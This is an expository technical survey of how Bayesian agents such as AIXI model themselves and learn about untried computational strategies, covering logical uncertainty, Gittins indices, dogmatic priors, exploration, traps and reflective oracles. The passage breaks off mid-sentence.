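# Self-models in Bayesian agents and what they can learn about untried ways of computing

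## What a Bayesian agent would have to know about its own thinking

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that assigns probabilities to the ways its world might work, revises them as evidence arrives, and picks the actions they favour. Most of the theory concerns the agent's beliefs about things outside it, such as the rules of a game, the odds of a slot machine or the habits of an opponent. A self-model is the part of its beliefs that predicts its own actions or computations. Research on self-models draws on decision theory, universal artificial intelligence (the mathematical theory of ideal learning agents) and agent foundations (the study of what an agent is and how one could reason well from inside the world it acts on).

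An agent with a self-model can ask what would happen if it thought differently. For example, an agent that has always solved its problems by a rule of thumb might ask whether a long search would do better. Its beliefs about the rule of thumb are based on a record of using it, but it has no such record for the search. It is unclear whether anything short of trying the search could make its beliefs about it accurate.

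### The agent and its beliefs

In the usual formal setting, an agent and its environment take turns. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the agent's action for every possible history, or a probability for each action if the agent randomises. An environment gives the probability of each percept for every history and action. It may change over time, and it may contain other agents that are also learning.

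The agent does not know which environment it faces. Veness and colleagues, in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), set out the Bayesian way of coping with this. The agent starts with a class of possible environments and a weight on each, the prior. After every new piece of experience it revises the weights by Bayes' rule, and the revised weights are the posterior. For a candidate environment $\nu$, a history $h$, an action $a$ and a percept $e$, the new weight is

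$$w(\nu \mid h,a,e) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid h,a)}{\xi(e \mid h,a)},$$

where $\xi$ is the weighted average of what all the candidates predicted. A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average did. Take a slot machine that pays out on either 80% or 20% of pulls, with equal prior weight on each. The average prediction of a payout is 50%, so a single payout raises the weight of the generous hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5, which is 0.8.

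To choose among policies the agent compares their expected values. The value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h$ that ends just before turn $t$ is

$$V^{\pi}(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big],$$

the average total of future rewards $r_k$ if the agent follows $\pi$, with rewards counting for less the later they come (the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1). A Bayes-optimal agent follows whichever policy has the highest value under its current weights. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, is the extreme case: it treats every computable environment as a candidate and favours the simple ones, so that each extra bit in the program that describes an environment halves that program's weight.

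This definition specifies which policy the agent follows but not how the agent finds that policy, and finding it is most of the work for a real agent.

### Self-models, reflective models and strategies

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, but he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, she is too small to hold a full model of it, and the action she takes is itself a fact about it.

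Alexei has no self-model and doesn't need one. An agent comes a little closer to Emmy if it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues build such an agent by replacing candidate environments with candidate "universes", each of which generates the entire history, including the agent's own actions. This gives the agent what they call a self-model, which predicts the next action given the history, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept given the history and that action. The agent updates its beliefs twice a turn, first on the action it takes and then on the percept that follows, so its own actions become evidence about what sort of universe it is in.

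A reflective model is a model of the world that contains the agent's own reasoning process, including the agent's use of that same model. This is stronger than a self-model, which an agent can have without having a reflective model. For example, Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, predicts its own future actions but keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about its environment, so Meulemans and colleagues still classify it as an agent separate from the world it models.

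An agent could predict every action it will ever take and still be wrong about the computational strategy that produces those actions. A computational strategy is a procedure for turning observations into a decision, such as a heuristic, a search or a method of proof. Two chess programs that play the same move in every position have the same policy, but they use different strategies if one looks the move up in an enormous table and the other searches ahead. An agent that correctly identifies its own strategy could still know nothing about what a different one would produce.

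The last pair of terms comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. *Chaining Value Functions for Off-Policy Learning* (2022) describes off-policy learning as learning about policies other than the one that generated the agent's experience. On-policy beliefs concern what follows from the actions the agent does take, and the standard guarantees cover only these. In *Exploration Potential* (2016), Jan Leike defines on-policy value convergence: as time passes, the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following approaches the true value. Bayesian agents have this property if their prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive probability to the process that generates their experience. The agent's model of its environment as a whole may still stay wrong, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement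 Learning* (2016), explains that the agent does not learn what the actions it never takes would have been worth.

### A procedure with a record and a procedure without one

Suppose an agent has used procedure A, such as a rule of thumb, on 1,000 problems of some kind and succeeded on 600. It could also use procedure B, such as a long search, but never has. B is an untried strategy, meaning a computational strategy that the agent could use but has never used to choose an action. What would happen if the agent used B on problem 1,001?

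The agent may not know what B would output on this problem or what effect that output would have. It also may not know how much time and energy B would use, or what other thinking it would have to forgo to run B.

An agent can know what B will output without knowing whether that output will work or arrive in time. If the problem is to find a route across a city, the agent might be sure that B will output the coast road but have no idea whether that road is under water. If the problem is to factor a large number, the agent can check any proposed answer by multiplying, but it has no idea which answer B will give. The agent may also be right about both the route and the state of the road and still fail because B takes too long, giving the perfect route after the last ferry has left.

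Different kinds of evidence also bear on B's output, the world's response and B's running time. If B is deterministic and the agent knows both B's code and the problem, logic already fixes B's output, as it fixes a digit of pi. How the world responds is an empirical matter. Running time is partly logical and partly empirical, because the number of steps follows from B's code while the length of each step depends on the machine.

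If A and B both recommend the coast road, then for Alexei the drive is the same whichever of them he used, leaving aside the computing resources each takes, because only his button presses reach the game. For Emmy, the drive may depend on which one she used. Her world may contain copies of her, or others who predict her, and their behavior may depend on how she reasons as well as on what she does. Demski and Garrabrant treat such cases as a central difficulty for decision theory.

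### What counts as not acting

Could the agent find out about B without acting? It depends on what the agent has to refrain from.

It might refrain only from physical action. Then it leaves the world alone but may compute as much as it likes, and that includes running B. It can run B on problem 1,001 and read off the answer, or run B on old problems for which it has kept the correct solutions. In this way it observes B's outputs and B's cost directly. For the world's response to a new kind of answer it still has to fall back on its existing model. (The boundary is blurry for an agent like Emmy, since running a program uses electricity and time like any other event in her world.)

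Under a much harsher restriction, the agent can never run B. It can only study B's code, draw on its experience of similar procedures, and perhaps use someone else's report. This is sometimes enough to prove, for example, that B always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that B solves every problem A solves. But for many programs, nobody knows a quicker way to find the output than to carry out the steps, and an agent that traces B's code line by line has more or less run it.

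Alternatively, the agent may run both procedures on each new problem but always submit A's answer. It still acts on every problem and receives feedback, but what it learns about B depends on the form of that feedback. If the agent later sees the correct solution, it can grade B's answers as strictly as A's. If it learns only whether the submitted answer worked, it often can't grade B's answer when the two procedures disagree, and those are the problems on which the choice between them matters most.

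Whether the agent can learn something about B without acting can therefore depend on whether running B counts as acting. An agent that is allowed to run B can easily find out how long it takes, but may be unable to find out otherwise. If nobody has ever driven one of B's peculiar routes, no amount of private running will reveal whether drivers would put up with them. An untried strategy may also have been examined already, since B would still be untried after a thousand runs alongside A if its routes had never been used.

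### Logical omniscience

The standard theory leaves out much of this because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The assumption comes from the way people usually apply the axioms of probability, which gives logical truths probability 1, contradictions probability 0, and logically equivalent statements equal probability. If the agent knows B's code and the problem, then the statement "B outputs the coast road" either follows from what it knows or contradicts it, so the agent must give it probability 1 or 0.

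Such an agent can learn nothing by running B. Let $E$ be the true report of B's output. Since $P(E) = 1$, for any hypothesis $H$

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \wedge E)}{P(E)} = P(H).$$

The agent already knows what B would output and how many steps it would take. Running B therefore changes none of its beliefs, so the agent's best action stays the same. If running B has any downside, the agent does better not to run it. The same argument applies to every other computation whose code and input the agent knows. When the agent asks what would happen if it thought differently, it can only be uncertain about how the world would respond to a different action.

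AIXI is an agent of this kind. It is uncertain about which program generates its world, but never about what a given program would output. Demski and Garrabrant make the same observation about Alexei, who may be unsure which game he is playing but not which inputs would lead to which outputs in a given game. He may look for information to rule out some of the games, but never to change the way he thinks. AIXI's certainty about what every program would output makes it uncomputable, so no program could implement it.

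The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of personal probability, had run into the difficulty half a century earlier. The theory treats probabilities as one person's degrees of belief and uses them to guide that person's choices. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Under the theory, people should act on the logical implications of everything they know. The digit is one of those implications, so the person would have to compute it even if the computing cost more than the prize. If the prize is ten dollars and the machine time costs fifty, a sensible person gives each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten and guesses. But the theory requires each of those probabilities to be 0 or 1, so the sensible person is incoherent. Savage wondered whether one could repair the theory by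 "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether the repair would lead to paradox.

Ian Hacking took up the puzzle in the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He held that it is entirely general and applies as much to logical consequence as to pi. That seems right, because anyone who knows the premises but has not yet drawn the conclusion is in the bettor's position. So is an agent that has B's code but has not run it.

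I. J. Good, another statistician, was willing to let probabilities change through thought alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and chess was one of his examples. A player who studies a position for ten minutes observes nothing new, since she already knew the rules and could see the pieces, but the probability she gives to winning may rise or fall with each line she works out. Bayes' rule, in the form given above, cannot represent this, because the weights change only when a percept arrives. Treating the result of a calculation as a percept would require the agent to have reasonable probabilities for results it has not yet calculated, but the axioms that normally constrain probabilities require certainty about those results. Uncertainty about what a fully specified computation will output is called logical uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant list it among the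 major open problems, although logical inductors, a type of computable reasoner that Garrabrant helped to devise, are some progress towards a solution.

The agent's probability that B will succeed on problem 1,001 is partly dynamic in Good's sense, meaning that it can change when the agent thinks harder about B, without any new information from outside. It can also change when the agent learns something about the road.

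## Why experience with one strategy may not correct beliefs about another

An agent that has used procedure A on 1,000 problems and succeeded on 600 knows A's success rate quite well. Whether those results are evidence about procedure B, which it has never used, depends on how the agent thought A and B were related before it started.

### Independent beliefs

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the long-run success rates of the two procedures. Suppose the agent starts out treating them as independent, so that learning one of them would not change its beliefs about the other. Suppose also that it has a uniform prior on each, meaning that it considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After 600 successes and 400 failures with A, Bayes' rule gives

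$$p(\theta_A,\theta_B \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \theta_A^{600}(1-\theta_A)^{400}\times 1,$$

where the 1 is the prior density of $\theta_B$. The data do not involve $\theta_B$, so its distribution is still uniform. The agent's estimate for A is now 601/1002, which is 0.6 to three decimal places, and its estimate for B is exactly 0.5. Another million uses of A would leave the estimate for B at 0.5.

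An agent that looks only one step ahead uses whichever procedure it thinks is more likely to succeed on the current problem. It estimates A's chance of success at 0.6 and B's at 0.5, so it uses A. The result shifts its estimate for A slightly and leaves its estimate for B unchanged. The agent will therefore keep using A unless its estimate for A falls below 0.5, which is extremely unlikely if A's true rate is about 0.6. If B's true rate is 0.8, the agent misses about 200 successes in every 1,000 problems, and it observes nothing that would reveal this.

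The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout. It has 1,000 pieces of evidence, and none of them is about B.

### When a far-sighted agent tries B

An agent that cares about later problems has a reason to try B even though A looks better now, because it can use what it learns. Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. John Gittins solved the version with discounted rewards in the 1970s. His solution gives each option a number, now called its Gittins index, and the best policy is always to take the option with the highest index. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* explains the index as the guaranteed fixed reward per turn that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that reward and trying the option.

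A has such a long record that one can treat it as a sure payoff of 0.6, so the agent should try B if B's index is above 0.6.

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes the index from a recursion. Write the agent's estimate for B as $s/n$. The uniform prior corresponds to $s=1$ and $n=2$. Each use of B adds 1 to $n$, and each success also adds 1 to $s$. If $\lambda$ is the sure payoff and $\gamma$ the discount factor, then the advantage of being free to use B is

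$$V(s,n)=\max\Big\{\tfrac{s}{n}-\lambda+\gamma\Big[\tfrac{s}{n}\,V(s{+}1,n{+}1)+\big(1-\tfrac{s}{n}\big)V(s,n{+}1)\Big],\;0\Big\}.$$

The term $s/n-\lambda$ is what the agent immediately gains or loses by using B instead of taking the sure payoff. The square brackets hold the expected advantage after the agent has seen the result. The 0 stands for giving up on B and taking the sure payoff from then on. The index is the smallest $\lambda$ at which $V$ is 0. B has infinitely many possible records, which is why *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, calls the computation nontrivial. Edwards stops the recursion after a fixed number of steps and uses an approximate value there, which causes little error because distant rewards are heavily discounted.

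With a discount factor of 0.5, each problem matters half as much as the one before, and B's index from the recursion is about 0.559. If A's sure payoff equaled that index, the first use of B would give up 0.059, and the expected later gain would also be worth 0.059. Against A's actual payoff of 0.6, the first use gives up 0.1 for an expected later gain worth only about 0.042, so the agent stays with A. With a discount factor of 0.9, B's index is 0.7029 in Weber's table, so the agent tries B because its index is above 0.6.

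A simple plan gives a rough check on both answers. The agent uses B once, keeps it for ever if it succeeds, and goes back to A for ever if it fails. The trial costs 0.1. It succeeds with probability one half, and a success raises the estimate for B to 2/3, which is 1/15 more than A's 0.6. The expected net gain is therefore

$$-0.1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{15}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This comes to +0.2 at a discount factor of 0.9, exactly 0 at 0.75, and about −0.07 at 0.5. The best plan does a little better than this one because it lets the agent drop B later if an early success turns out to have been luck. Trying B therefore becomes worthwhile at a discount factor somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75.

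However, a far-sighted agent can also end up permanently wrong about B. Weber notes that once the agent switches to the sure payoff, its information about the other option stops changing, so it never has a reason to switch back. At a discount factor of 0.9, a single failure lowers B's index from 0.7029 to 0.5001, so an agent whose first trial of B fails returns to A for good. If B's true rate is 0.8, this happens to one agent in five. When longer unlucky runs in Weber's table are also counted, more than a quarter of such agents abandon B, although it is the better procedure. They are still following the policy that maximises their expected discounted reward given their prior, because finding out the truth about B with certainty is not worthwhile under that prior.

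### A shared cause

These results depend on the assumption that the two success rates are independent. Suppose instead that both procedures rely on the same street map. If the map is accurate, A succeeds on 60% of problems and B on 80%. If the map is out of date, A succeeds on 40% and B on 20%. The agent takes these figures as given and starts by giving the map an even chance of being accurate, so its initial estimate of B's success rate is 0.5, as before.

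A single success with A now raises the probability that the map is accurate to 0.6, and the estimate for B to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Each further success multiplies the odds that the map is accurate by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. After 600 successes and 400 failures, the odds are $1.5^{200}$ to 1, or about $10^{35}$ to 1. The estimate for B is then almost exactly 0.8, though the agent has never used B, and even an agent that looks only one step ahead will switch to it.

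The Gittins calculation no longer applies here. In *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) explain that it requires options to stay "frozen" while the agent is not using them. If A and B share a map, B's estimate changes every time the agent uses A. In Chakravorty and Mahajan's example, a clinical trial, the prior beliefs about the treatments are independent. They warn that an index rule need not be optimal in variants of the problem that lack features such as frozen options.

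A Bayesian agent can form an accurate belief about an untried strategy if it is right about how the strategies are connected, but results with A cannot establish that connection. Suppose someone had tuned B to the errors in the old map, so that B succeeds on 20% of problems when the map is accurate and on 80% when it is out of date. The same 1,000 results would then lower the estimate for B to 0.2. This account of B and the original one give the same probability to every result with A, so those results cannot favor either account. If the agent gives the two accounts equal weight, its estimate for B is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2, which is 0.5 again, because it has learned that the map is accurate but not whether an accurate map helps or hurts B.

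The agent may have evidence about the connection from elsewhere. For example, it may have compared a rule of thumb with a long search on 40 other kinds of problem and found that the search did better on 35. That is a good reason to expect B to do well if B is a typical search and this is a typical problem. How likely the agent thinks those two conditions are again depends on its prior.

### Which errors last

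An agent corrects an overestimate of an untried strategy sooner than an underestimate. Suppose an agent that looks one step ahead starts with an estimate of 0.8 for B's success rate, held as strongly as if it had seen B succeed 8 times in 10, but the true rate is 0.3. The agent uses B because its estimate is higher than A's rate of 0.6. If B succeeds at its true rate, the agent's estimate after $n$ uses is $(8+0.3n)/(10+n)$. This falls below 0.6 after seven uses, and the agent returns to A with about two fewer successes than if it had used A throughout.

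An agent might be as pessimistic about B as if it had seen B succeed 2 times in 10, when B's true rate is 0.8. It never uses B, so after 1,000 problems it still estimates B's success rate at 0.2 and has had about 200 fewer successes than if it had used B.

The agent will not discover every overestimate. If it puts B at 0.5 and the truth is 0.3, it will never find out, because 0.5 is not enough to make it use B. This error does no harm, since A really is better. When an error makes the agent use a worse procedure, the results give it evidence against the error, but an error that makes it avoid a better procedure also prevents it from gathering the evidence that would correct the error.

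This assumes the agent can survive its mistakes. If B had wrecked the car on its first use, the optimistic agent would not have had seven tries.

### What AIXI learns and does not learn

The same gap appears in universal artificial intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe what AIXI learns. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's own policy, $\mu$ the true environment, $\xi$ the agent's weighted average of all environments, and $h_t$ the history up to turn $t$. Then, with probability 1,

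$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\;\to\;0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

This is on-policy convergence, which corresponds to the agent's estimate for A settling at A's true rate. No such result holds in general for actions that AIXI does not take.

AIXI is not guaranteed to find the best actions, even eventually. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the value of its policy approaches the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not have this property for the class of all computable environments. They attribute this to discounting, which makes early rewards count for more than later ones, so the agent has to start exploiting what it knows as soon as possible. At that stage it knows little and relies heavily on its prior, and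 if it then explores too little, the prior's biases remain.

Game theorists call the stable state that can result a self-confirming equilibrium. In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), every player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. For example, a shop may keep its prices high because its owner thinks a cut would start a price war. The owner may be wrong, but as long as the shop never cuts its prices, nothing contradicts the belief. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (1993) contains a closely related idea, in which each player's strategy is optimal given their own beliefs and the play they observe matches what those beliefs predict. An agent that uses A forever and puts B at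 0.5 is in the same position, except that its outcomes depend on chance rather than on other players.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter show that for almost any way of behaving, however poor, there is a prior that makes AIXI stick to it. They call such a prior dogmatic.

1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always submit A's answer", and a small positive number $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary AIXI prior, that is, a weighted average that gives every computable environment some positive weight.

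2. Define a new environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0, and goes on doing so for ever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.

3. Form the new prior $\xi' = \tfrac12\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. Every computable environment still has positive weight in it, so an agent with this prior is still a version of AIXI. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.)

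4. Consider any history in which the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the same probability to everything the agent has seen, Bayes' rule has not moved any weight between them. Once rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ on $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ on $\xi$, however long the history.

If the agent deviates from $\pi$, it gets nothing if $\nu$ is right and at most 1, the highest possible value, otherwise. The expected value of deviating is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. So if $\xi$ predicts a value above $\varepsilon$ for following $\pi$, that is the agent's only optimal choice.

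With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell, so it will stick with almost any policy. If the policy works reasonably well, a much weaker belief is enough to keep the agent from deviating. For A, which succeeds 60% of the time, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is sufficient. The agent then gives hell a probability of two thirds and values any deviation at no more than one third, so it never submits an answer that differs from A's.

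This prior gives the true environment positive weight, which is the grain of truth that on-policy convergence requires. The agent will predict the results of using A very well, but its belief that doing anything else will go badly will be exactly as strong after a billion problems as at the start.

Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half of them right. In their bandit example, it can keep AIXI on any arm that gives some reward. The result also holds for Bayesian learners in general if one may choose their prior weights freely.

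Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Requiring that the language be easy to translate into some standard language and back doesn't rule out the dogmatic prior, because a language that builds it in can pass this test. Translating in one direction takes roughly as many extra bits as it takes to describe $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and translating in the other takes only 7 bits if $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Someone would also have to choose the standard language.

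There are exceptions. The threat of hell cannot deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences. Bayes-optimal agents also approach the best possible value in some worlds where they can always get from any situation to any other, provided they look further and further ahead as time goes on. No mistake is permanent there, and the agent always has enough future left to make learning worthwhile.

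### Exploration

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own beliefs recommend. Suppose it uses B on every problem whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and otherwise uses whichever procedure looks better. After a million problems it has tried B 1,000 times, enough to know B's success rate about as well as it knew A's at the start, but these trials make up only 0.1% of its decisions. Over time, its estimate for B approaches the true rate and the share of problems used for exploring goes to zero.

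Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, needs no schedule. On each problem, the agent draws a success rate for each procedure at random from its current beliefs and uses the procedure with the higher draw. If it treats A's success rate as known to be 0.6 and has a uniform prior on B's, it draws a rate above 0.6 for B, and so uses B, with probability 0.4. If B fails on the first try, that probability falls to 0.16, so the agent may still try B again, whereas the agent with the Gittins index stopped after an unlucky start. If B succeeds on 8 of its first 10 tries, the probability rises to about 0.88.

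In general environments, the agent draws a whole environment from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again. It can also escape a dogmatic prior this way. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it draws the hell environment about 99 times in 100 and follows $\pi$. On the other draws it may deviate from $\pi$, and if the reward that follows is not 0, it learns that it is not in the hell environment.

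*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) compares three agents that explore in different ways. The agents' guarantees concern the gap between the best value an agent could achieve from its current position and the value of what it actually does.

| Agent | How it explores | What happens to the gap over time |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Adds periods of exploration to Bayes-optimal behavior | Its average over all turns so far goes to zero |
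| Thompson sampling | Acts on an environment drawn at random from its beliefs | Its expected size goes to zero |
| Inq | Sets out at random on "expeditions" chosen to change its beliefs as much as possible | The gap itself goes to zero |

Inq's guarantee requires randomness, because no deterministic agent can achieve it for all computable environments. Another approach is optimism, which Leike and Hutter also mention as a remedy. An optimistic agent assumes that what it has not tried is good until it sees otherwise, so it tends to make errors that using B would expose.

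These guarantees apply to the long run and set no limit on how long the agent may take to learn about B. They also depend on the assumption that trying an action shows what would ordinarily happen if the agent chose it, which is doubtful for agents that reason about their own program. In addition, a general requirement to explore is weaker than a requirement to test particular hypotheses about how to decide.

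### Traps

Suppose B's route crosses a frozen lake. In one possible world, the ice holds and B is the best procedure available. In another, the ice breaks and the agent never solves another problem. If the agent's evidence is the same in both worlds until it uses B, no policy can do well in both, because an agent that tries B can solve no more problems in the second world, and one that never tries it is stuck with A in the first.

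An agent can be asymptotically optimal in every environment, even ones like this, because the definition compares its policy with the best policy from where the agent is now. Once the agent has fallen through the ice, every policy has the same value, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter object that an agent can satisfy the weakest of the three guarantees by walking into a trap. They add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

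Catt draws the stronger conclusion that, in a dangerous world, an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated by one of its own tests, because it has to keep testing things that it cannot rule out as improvements.

He therefore describes an agent called Mentee, which gives up asymptotic optimality and explores only by doing what a mentor, such as a human, would do. Over time it asks for help less often and learns to do better than the mentor. In experiments on a 10-by-10 grid with traps, Mentee outperformed the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps. This works because the mentor already knows which squares are safe, or at least acts as if he did. If the mentor has never crossed the lake either, Mentee's exploration will not reveal whether the ice would hold.

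An agent that avoids strategy B for good reason can have exactly the same record as one that avoids it because of a dogmatic prior. Both have always used strategy A and seen it succeed on 60% of problems. If B is in fact a poor strategy, the dogmatic agent is right about it, but not because of anything it learned from using A.

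## Whether an agent's model of the world can contain the agent

An agent that always uses procedure A can learn about procedure B only through connections between the two already in its prior. With a reflective model, which contains the agent's own reasoning, the agent could also work out what would happen if that reasoning used B instead of A.

It is not obvious that a reflective model can exist. An agent that tries to predict a world it is part of may run into a contradiction, even with unlimited computing power. If its computing power is limited, it also has to fit a model of itself inside itself.

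### Contradiction

Suppose a program predicts every morning whether a driver will take the coast road or the inland road, and the driver reads the prediction and takes the other road. The program is wrong every day, and improving it would not help.

A machine could replace the driver by running a copy of the prediction program and doing the opposite of what it predicts. If the prediction program always finishes, so does the machine, whose code is only slightly longer. So for every deterministic predictor that always finishes, there is a computable world, hardly more complicated than the predictor, in which the predictor is always wrong. If the predictor outputs probabilities instead, the machine can take whichever road has the lower predicted probability. The predictor then never assigns more than 50% to what actually happens, although the machine's behavior is completely regular. An agent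 can do the same to itself by predicting its own action and then taking a different one.

A learner that eventually succeeds in every computable world therefore can't be computable, because the machine that contradicts it would be a computable world in which it fails. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that tells whether any ordinary program will ever finish, would let the learner learn every ordinary computable world. But a world that contains a second learner of the same kind also contains a halting oracle, and the oracle can't answer such questions about programs that use it. A stronger oracle could answer them, but not the same questions about programs that use the stronger oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that this gap between the best predictor and the worlds it considers persists for any deterministic oracle.

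### Size

Now take an agent with ordinary limits. On each turn it treats every program of up to $l$ bits as a hypothesis about its world and runs each one for up to $t$ steps. There are $2^l$ programs of exactly $l$ bits, so a turn costs the agent about $2^l \times t$ steps. With $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000$, this is

$$2^{20} \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}048{,}576{,}000,$$

or about a billion steps. (Counting the shorter programs as well at most doubles it.) A hypothesis that simulated the agent step by step would have to get through this billion within its own allowance of 1,000. That leaves it less than a thousandth of a step for each program the agent runs.

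Giving every hypothesis more time doesn't help, because the agent takes $2^l$ times as many steps as any hypothesis gets, whatever $t$ is. If $t$ is a million, the agent takes about a trillion steps, which is still a million times more.

The obstacle is running time, not code length. The agent's program is little more than a loop that runs each candidate one after another, so for a larger $l$ it could easily be short enough to be a candidate. But the agent would cut that candidate off long before it had finished simulating a single turn. A reader commenting on the essay *Embedded World-Models* generalises the point, writing that "search over all practical strategies and follow the best ones" is usually not itself a practical strategy.

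If the agent's behavior is regular, a hypothesis can predict it without simulating the agent. The hypothesis "the agent always takes the coast road" needs hardly any computing and may be right for a thousand days. However, it only summarizes the agent's past behavior, which includes no uses of B.

### How AIXI loses the grain of truth

AIXI has no time limit, so size is not a problem for it, but the contradiction still is. It considers every computable environment but is not computable itself.

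*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, although a version that accepts any value within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best is. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of estimates that approach the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. For example, a program can run another program and output "never stops", then change its output to "stops" if the other program stops. The output changes at most once and ends up right, but the output might be wrong while the other program is still running.

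Suppose two AIXIs play a repeated game. The first one's environment includes the second, which isn't computable, so in general the environment isn't computable either. It is therefore not among the first agent's candidates and has a prior weight of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so no evidence can raise a weight of zero. The agent's prior lacks a grain of truth, and the agent loses the guarantee that its on-policy predictions will become accurate. Its predictions may still be good, for example if the second AIXI makes the same move every time, but no theorem guarantees that they will be.

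AIXI has similar trouble if it tries to model itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict, although the process that produces them is outside its hypotheses. In one of their examples, the world repeats each action back to the agent, so that it sees a 1 whenever it plays a 1. Even so, for some sequences of actions, the joint probability that the agent's model gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero. This is a worst case, because an adversary chooses the actions, and the agent might never choose them itself. Rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 is also enough for it to learn any deterministic environment.

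The grain of truth problem, which goes back to Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 work on repeated games, is whether any large class of policies contains the best policies for Bayesian agents who believe that the others' policies come from that class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Take all the policies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", together with the one that never defects first. A Bayesian who believes that the opponent uses one of these policies does best by using one of them too. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class. Leike and colleagues consider this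 typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction with a hypothetical device that may sometimes answer at random. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program and a threshold $p$ between 0 and 1, and it asks whether the probability that the program outputs 1 is greater than $p$. The program may toss coins. It may also consult the same oracle, even about itself. For programs that always finish with a 0 or a 1, the rules are:

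- If the probability is above $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below $p$, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

By repeatedly halving the range, an agent can use ten queries to find a program's probability of outputting 1 to within about 0.001.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $x$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $1-x$ were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes, which would make $1-x$ equal to 0. If $1-x$ were below ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, which would make $1-x$ equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $x$ must be ½. The oracle therefore answers yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs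 1 half the time.

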